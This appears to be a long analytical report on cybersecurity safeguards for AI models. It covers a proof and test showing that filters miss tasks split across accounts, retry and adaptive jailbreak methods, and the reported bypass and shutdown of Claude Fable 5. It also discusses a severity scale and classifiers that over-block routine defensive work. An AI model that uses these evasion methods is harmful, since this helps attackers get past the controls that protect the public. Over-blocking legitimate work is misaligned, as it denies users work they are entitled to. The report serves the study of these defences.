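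Suppose the bookshop's chatbot gets three questions about the detective novel, each from a different account: where the butler was at nine o'clock, when the hall clock stopped, and who had a key to the library. The accounts could belong to three readers, each stuck on a different chapter, or to one reader who can work out who the murderer is from the three answers. The bookshop's log contains the same questions, accounts and times in either case. A filter that relies only on the log must therefore act the same way in both, so it either gives away the ending or refuses to answer at least one innocent reader.

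The paper assumes an "ideal defender" that has every advantage except knowing who combines the answers. This defender sees every request from every user, knows which accounts the service can link, and has unlimited computing power. It can even know exactly what each request would contribute to a forbidden task.

A better analysis of the same requests would not help either. Classifier scores, draft answers and the model's activations are all computed from the requests, so they are also the same whether the bookshop has three readers or one. Ball and colleagues used time-lock puzzles to prove a different limit, which applies to filters with less computing power than the model.

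### The price of stopping a single attempt

The ideal defender can still stop an attack by refusing some requests from everyone. Because the attacker needs every piece, the cheapest method is to pick the piece that the fewest ordinary users ask for and refuse it to all of them. If the service does this only some of the time, and each attacker gets one attempt per piece, the lowest possible attack success rate is:

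1 − B/D

B is the number of ordinary requests the service is willing to block on average, and D is the number of ordinary requests for the least popular piece. With several tasks, D is the sum of each task's number. Once B reaches D, no attack succeeds.

For example, suppose a task has four pieces and ordinary users make 100 requests for them, 25 for each piece. If the service may block only 1% of those requests, B is 1 and D is 25, so the attack still succeeds 96% of the time. To stop it completely, the service would have to refuse 25 of the 100 requests.

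A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If the service blocks each request with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and cannot tell attackers from ordinary users, the chance that all four pieces get through is:

0.99⁴ ≈ 96%

The defender can do much better if it can recognise ordinary users. Suppose everyone who regularly asks for a certain piece uses a long-standing account, while the attacker always uses a new one. The service can then refuse the first request from any unfamiliar account and still answer the regular users.

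The paper's data contain 91 tasks and 11,393 ordinary requests for pieces of them. In the most favourable grouping, all ordinary requests for a piece fell into one recognisable group. The service could then stop every attack by refusing only the first request for one piece of each task, which meant refusing 91 ordinary requests (0.8%). When every ordinary request also came from an unfamiliar account, the service had to refuse 1,998 of them (17.5%). For random groupings between these extremes, with refusals limited to 1% of ordinary requests, the median attack success rate was 80%.

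Real services may be anywhere in this range. Public data do not show how many of the people who ask for such things are regulars.

### What retries change

Now suppose the attacker in the example can try each piece twice. If blocks are independent, a piece fails only when the service blocks both attempts, which happens with a probability of 0.01², or one in 10,000. The chance of getting all four pieces is then:

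(1 − 0.01²)⁴ ≈ 99.96%

Real blocks are not independent, and the ideal defender can use this deliberately by choosing one piece and refusing it however often anyone asks. For R attempts per piece, the paper proves that the lowest possible attack success rate is:

1 − β / (d(R − (R − 1)β))

Here β is the share of ordinary requests that the service blocks, and d is the least popular piece's share of ordinary requests, a quarter in the example. With β at 1%, attack success is 96% for one attempt, as before, 98% for two, and 99.7% for sixteen.

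In this case, the rate rises because ordinary users who are refused also try again. Each further refusal uses up some of the 1%, so the service has to refuse the piece less often. If it counted each refused user only once, after all their attempts had failed, the rate would stay at 96% however many retries it allowed. Part of the damage from retries therefore depends on how a company counts mistaken refusals.

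Retries also let attacks succeed in the favourable case, where ordinary users are regulars. With the same 1% limit, the attack success rate is zero with one attempt, 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

Attackers can do better by learning from refusals. After each one, they can change the wording, language, timing or account and keep whatever works. The service learns much less, because a refusal does not show whether it stopped an attacker or an ordinary user. In tests, an attacker that used Thompson sampling, a standard method for finding the best of several options by trial and error, had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker that always sent requests in the same way.

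If some way of asking for each piece occasionally works, and the chance of success is the same on every attempt, enough attempts will get all the pieces. To prevent this, the service must refuse at least one piece every time anyone asks for it, including ordinary users. The argument does not apply in this form to a service that becomes stricter after every failed attempt, as TwinGate did, but becoming stricter about a piece also means refusing it to more of the ordinary users who need it.

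### The test with 91 tasks

To compare real filters with the ideal one, the researchers generated 500 programming tasks with forbidden purposes, which they ran only in a closed test environment. They kept tasks that two commercial models refused as a whole, that the attacker's open model could not solve, and whose pieces worked when combined. For every piece, they also required at least ten ordinary requests whose answers did the same job, which they checked by running the code. This left the 91 tasks, with 365 pieces in total.

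The researchers compared ten policies, including doing nothing. To count as usable, a policy could block at most 1% of the 11,393 matched requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic, which was mostly real chatbot conversations. The table shows the results for one attempt on 23 further tasks, from 11 families that the researchers had held back while developing the defences.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched ordinary requests blocked |
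|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads neutral notes on each request | 100% | 0% |
| Comparison with a list of known pieces | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Judge that also sees descriptions of forbidden tasks | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge that reads a running summary | 2.5% | 64.7% |
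| Exact knowledge of what each request provides | 0% | 25.5% |

Every policy that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks through. When attackers could try each piece twice and ordinary requests for the same pieces were common, the policies let 100% through.

The last policy in the table is the most informative because its mistakes cannot be explained by misreading a request. It stopped every attack, but only by refusing a quarter of the matched ordinary requests. When it kept a separate record for each account instead of a shared one, attackers with new accounts always succeeded. A hypothetical policy given information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack without blocking any ordinary users.

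### How far the result applies

The test is weaker evidence about particular products than the table suggests. Every policy with a language-model judge, including the clusters, used a small model with 2 billion parameters. The judge read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched ordinary requests began with a longer block of background text, so the judge rarely reached the actual question. TwinGate read only 64 tokens, less than 5% of a typical request. The researchers later corrected this for TwinGate and still found no setting that worked within the limits. Larger judges that read everything might do better, but they could not beat the proof's ideal defender, which is already assumed to have perfect understanding.

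The test also builds in the proof's main assumption, that no filter can tell the attacker's requests from matching ones. The researchers rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's and changed nothing else. Real attackers are often less careful. The people who attacked the cluster monitor reused their prompts, and the criminals whose logs Cisco Talos collected had left those logs exposed online. The proof allows a service to use every such trace, so the pessimistic conclusion applies only to attackers who leave none.

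Pieces are also easier to protect when few ordinary users need them. The result of 100% after two attempts comes from a test with about 12 matched ordinary requests for every attack request. With only one ordinary request per attack request, the judge with the running summary stayed within the limits and let 40% of attacks through at the first attempt, though 84% succeeded within five. Low ordinary demand should help defenders more in specialised weapons research than in programming, where attackers and ordinary developers need many of the same functions.

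The choice of 1% as the limit is partly a matter of judgement, because the limit applies only to people who ask for the same things as the attacker. In the researchers' tests on the new families, such requests made up between 0.06% and 5% of harmless traffic, so refusing a quarter of them would affect between about 0.02% and 1.3% of all harmless requests. The lower figure is below the 0.05% that Anthropic's weapons classifier refused, so a company might accept it. But a security professional who made such requests every day would still be refused about one time in four. The company would also need a complete list of forbidden tasks and their pieces, which the researchers had because they wrote the tasks themselves.

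### Identity checks and other ways out

The proof does not rule out defences that add evidence from outside the requests or limit what an attacker can do with the answers. The researchers suggest payment, rate limits, reliable ways to link accounts, and control over where the model's output can run.

If every person had a single account, all the pieces of a task would end up in one history. AI companies have begun to check identities, but not yet in a way that limits each person to one account. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company asks for a government photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie, in "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to a company spokesperson, the privacy policy in force since July 8 affects only a small group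 of users, whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned and who can use the check to appeal. An attacker whose separate requests all look harmless may never be flagged, and so may never have to show an ID.

A check on every new account would make more difference. In the test with 91 tasks and its extension to new families, attackers needed only a handful of accounts per task, but even a small burden per account would add up over many tasks. OpenAI already has a rule of this kind for organisations that want to use its advanced models in their own software. According to *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, each physical ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An attacker with one ID would need 270 days to send four pieces from four newly verified organisations, though someone with four stolen or borrowed IDs could do it in an afternoon.

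Such identity checks take some privacy away from honest users. Anthropic may collect a template of the user's facial geometry, and SC Media notes that users have criticised the data retention policies of Persona, the company that carries out the checks. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is. But for identity checks to stop split tasks, the service also has to keep each person's requests and search them together. A credential that proved someone had only one account without revealing their name would still leave the service with a detailed record of what that person asked.

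Other people would lose access altogether, because Anthropic accepts documents from most countries but not all, and rejects digital IDs, temporary paper IDs and student cards. Treating new accounts with suspicion also affects honest newcomers, who have no history to show they can be trusted.

Even a perfect identity system would only group each person's requests together. A monitor would still have to decide whether those requests add up to something harmful. In the 2025 test by Brown and colleagues, which assumed that the service could link all of a user's requests, most of the alarms were false. Two people with genuine IDs could also divide the questions and share the answers.

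Controlling how people use the answers avoids some of these problems. A company could let an agent run code only in a closed environment and give it access only to systems the user has permission to work on. The agent could then refuse to act on any other target, no matter which accounts had supplied the pieces. This would be inconvenient for programmers, who usually want to run the code on their own machines. It also does little about questions in a chat, because the service cannot control what people do with an explanation.

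## The Amazon report and the new classifier for Claude Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, and Anthropic shut the model down for all users. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to find flaws in software. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block their technique and brought the model back on July 1, 2026.

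Amazon's finding was separate from Pliny's disputed claim, and the published accounts of Amazon's technique mention neither look-alike letters nor a task split across chats. According to Anthropic, the researchers essentially asked the model to read some code and fix it. A harmful request can be worded the same way, without any disguise.

### From the report to the shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

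Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It imposed export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

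The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

### A request to read code and fix it

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the technique as asking the model to "read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws". According to the statement, the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known. After two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

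As with the request to check a login page, the wording does not show whether the program's owner or an intruder is asking. A request only for a repair is no safer, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and the fix shows where the old version is weak. Even a demonstration exploit has a harmless use, since programmers run one to confirm that a flaw is real and to check the repair.

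Anthropic checked whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in the report. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

This is good evidence that the flaws in the report were easy to find. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Fable 5 might have found much harder flaws if the researchers had given it different code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber capabilities unique to its Mythos-class models. To check that, an outsider would have to try the same prompt on code whose flaws the weaker models miss.

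### The dispute over the shutdown

The officials' best argument is that only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos 5's abilities for attacks. An administration official told Axios that the government did not consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small hole in the safeguards matters because of what else might get through it. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

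Officials also had reason to think a narrow bypass might soon become a broader one. The UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days, according to Anthropic's launch report, which is cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank.

Anthropic replied that perfect resistance is probably not possible for any developer at present. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, so that any jailbreaks found easily would be narrow, and to catch attackers through monitoring. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough reason to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models.

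The first part of this argument is well supported. CNAS describes a method from February 2026 that works against a filter even when the attacker learns only whether each prompt was blocked or allowed. The attacker randomly distorts blocked prompts until some get through, then uses the share that pass as a score to improve on. In April, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Whether layered defence is enough is less certain, because it depends on how quickly the monitoring works. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic detected the attackers only after some of their intrusions had succeeded.

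Security experts had another objection to the ban, that it hurt defenders. Katie Moussouris, who heads the company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that defenders cannot keep up with attackers unless AI models answer such questions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by June 15 other experts were also urging the government to lift the ban. The shutdown had also taken Mythos 5 away from the cyberdefenders who were using it.

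Based on the evidence published so far, Anthropic and the experts have the better case about how serious this finding was. The officials' worry about what might follow was reasonable, but an order based on nationality was a poor response because a US citizen could have used the same prompt. CNAS recommends a standing process in which the government reproduces a reported jailbreak, tries it on other companies' models and rates its severity before choosing a response. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a transparent and fair procedure.

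### What the new classifier does

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but with too little detail to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

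The 99% catch rate applies to a single technique. It does not measure how well the classifier handles other ways of asking for the same thing, or how many harmless requests it blocks. Anthropic acknowledged that the fix would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The increase was predictable, because the classifier had learned to react to something programmers do every day.

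When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone who repeats Amazon's test may therefore get much the same result, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. The new classifier is useful mainly if the code contains flaws that only Fable 5 could find.

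### How the safety margin works

Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, and this safety margin gives some protection against jailbreaks that Anthropic has not yet seen. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and truly dangerous ones score at least 80. If the classifier blocks everything from 80 up, a disguise that lowers the score by 10 points can get a dangerous request through, but if it blocks everything from 50 up, the disguise has to lower the score by more than 30. The lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 80.

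A post that Anthropic published after the model's return sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and says how Fable 5's classifiers should treat each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a client's network to test it, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
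| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing updates, studying past attacks | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Security professionals do high-risk work every day. Whether that work is legitimate depends on who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier usually cannot verify either. Prohibited tasks can also have defensive uses, but Anthropic blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders.

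Amazon's technique fell into several of these categories. Fixing simple flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other models can find is low-risk. Anthropic places the technique in the safety margin and says it involved only routine defensive work. But Anthropic also lists exploit development as high-risk, so the one demonstration exploit is hard to describe as routine defensive work, even though weaker models could write it too.

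The boundary between the two middle categories is particularly hard for a classifier to apply because it depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. Nobody can tell that from a request to check some code. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

### The burden on users

Users complained about the filters even before the July repair. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had handed routine work to Opus 4.8 during early tests, including the incident response and basic forensics that defenders do after an attack. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi found the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but still considered Fable 5 obviously the best model.

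According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that analysed Anthropic's safety report, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks triggered a safeguard and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands. The figure Anthropic gave at launch was much lower, at less than 5% of sessions. Benchmark tasks are longer and more technical than most conversations, so both figures can be right, and the higher one may be closer to what a professional programmer experienced.

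The critics' best argument is that such filters can make security worse. A classifier that reacts to the subject of cybersecurity rather than to signs of an attack takes the best tool away from the people who repair flaws, while attackers can use other models. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

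### Changes in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, reduced the burden. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards than with the previous ones on Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, so not all of it is due to the classifiers getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

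The model is still not allowed to search for flaws in compiled programs, the form of code that computers run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that attackers often lack the source code, so this kind of search is more often used for attacks. The new rule is much easier to apply than the old one, since a classifier can detect which form the code is in but not how hard its flaws are to find. The rule is also crude, because much of the world's important software is open source, and attackers can read that code as easily as defenders can.

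As a result, Anthropic now permits much of what led to the shutdown in June. In one test, an automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic classified both as allowed, but it still forbids writing working exploits.

The looser rules did not noticeably weaken the protection against more serious requests. In Anthropic's test, an AI attacker could make 400 calls to the model to reach a goal such as encrypting a victim's files. It could see when a safeguard had blocked it, go back to an earlier point and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. But Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Claude Opus 5, because Fable 5.1 is more capable and Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for it.

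The evidence for a further improvement in Fable 5.2 is weaker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) says that Fable keeps strong cybersecurity safeguards and that organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos through an expanded verification programme. The programme helps professionals who pass the check, but it doesn't make the filter more accurate. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers the new version, still tells people who do routine security work to expect "high fallback rates".

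Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that cybersecurity is still one of the harder subjects. To make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, the company charges for some blocked requests, but only in the areas where it had the fewest false positives as of September. Those areas include biology but not cybersecurity. According to the help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a programmer can trigger a block with text that someone else wrote.

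### Thirty days of stored requests

Layered defence also required Fable 5's users to accept 30-day data retention, which Anthropic acknowledged had "real costs" for its relations with customers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business customers that safety monitoring had become closely linked to potential government visibility.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that keeps the records in customer-controlled cloud storage. By default, the customer's staff do any human review. Anthropic is introducing the system in phases from autumn 2026, and until it is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with no records kept.

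This should ease many companies' privacy concerns, and Anthropic says the system still detects misuse very well. But if each customer keeps its own records, it will presumably be harder for a monitor that looks for split tasks to link requests from different customers. For the exempt customers, there are no stored records to search during the transition. The risk may be small if those customers are established companies, although an attacker could use a stolen employee account.

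### The draft severity scale

Much of the argument in June was about how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no common measure. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even an expert's work |
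| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it.

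Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became known in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw at that time, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. A jailbreak that does this today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0 if one accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. An official could reply that assessors should score what the technique might find in harder code, not only what it found in Amazon's test. The scale would have narrowed this disagreement to a question both sides could test, though it would not have settled it.

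### Scoring look-alike letters and split tasks

Suppose someone discovers that look-alike letters hide requests for exploits from the classifier, while the main model still understands them and complies. The scale works well for this case. If the trick works for many kinds of attack, it scores high on breadth. It also scores high on ease, because a short program can swap the letters, and it gets the full score for discoverability once someone posts it online. The score for capability gain falls if the strange spelling confuses the model and only an expert can tell which exploits work. If a weaker model could have written the same exploits, capability gain is zero and the other scores no longer matter. The developer could probably convert the letters back to normal quickly, so assessors would have little reason to raise the level.

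Suppose someone gets five harmless pieces of code from Fable 5 in five separate chats, and a weaker model joins them into an attack. Jones and colleagues do not count this kind of attack as a jailbreak. If an assessor scores it anyway, the score on the first axis depends on whether they assess each answer or the finished attack. Each answer alone has a capability gain of zero, which would end the assessment. The finished attack might score high, but Fable 5 did not write it. A fair assessor would have to compare the weaker model's work with and without Fable 5's help, and the draft does not explain how.

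Scores on the other axes depend on what the assessor counts as the technique. The general idea of splitting tasks is public and works on many subjects, so it would score high on breadth and discoverability. A particular plan for splitting one task may work only once and be known only to its inventor, so it would score close to zero on both. Ease of weaponisation is also unclear, because dividing a task may take a person hours but a program only seconds.

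Testers have already run into this problem with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as requests for fixes and tests to verify them. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit with the help of a less capable model.

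Anthropic points out that the weaker model supplied the critical steps and that the testers had to do a lot of manual work for each task. It also expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided. If so, the capability gain is zero, but an assessor would need to measure this rather than rely on Anthropic's expectation. Jones and colleagues made such a measurement in 2024 and found that the strong model's help ranged from slight to decisive, depending on the weak model.

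CNAS proposed a set of axes shortly before Anthropic published its own. Three roughly match Anthropic's, but the fourth, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth would help to rate escalation, which needs several turns, but would be of little use for rating a task split across separate chats, where every conversation can be short and harmless.

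### Revisions since July

The September system card lists the same four axes as the July draft. In it, Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as one that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. Anthropic reports no evidence of such a jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.

The Frontier Model Forum's November rating system was the larger development, and its three criteria correspond closely to Anthropic's first three axes. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. CVSS rates a flaw in a particular product, so it suits a bypass of one company's classifier reasonably well. But a split task may combine permitted answers from several companies' models, none of which has a flaw that its developer could fix alone.
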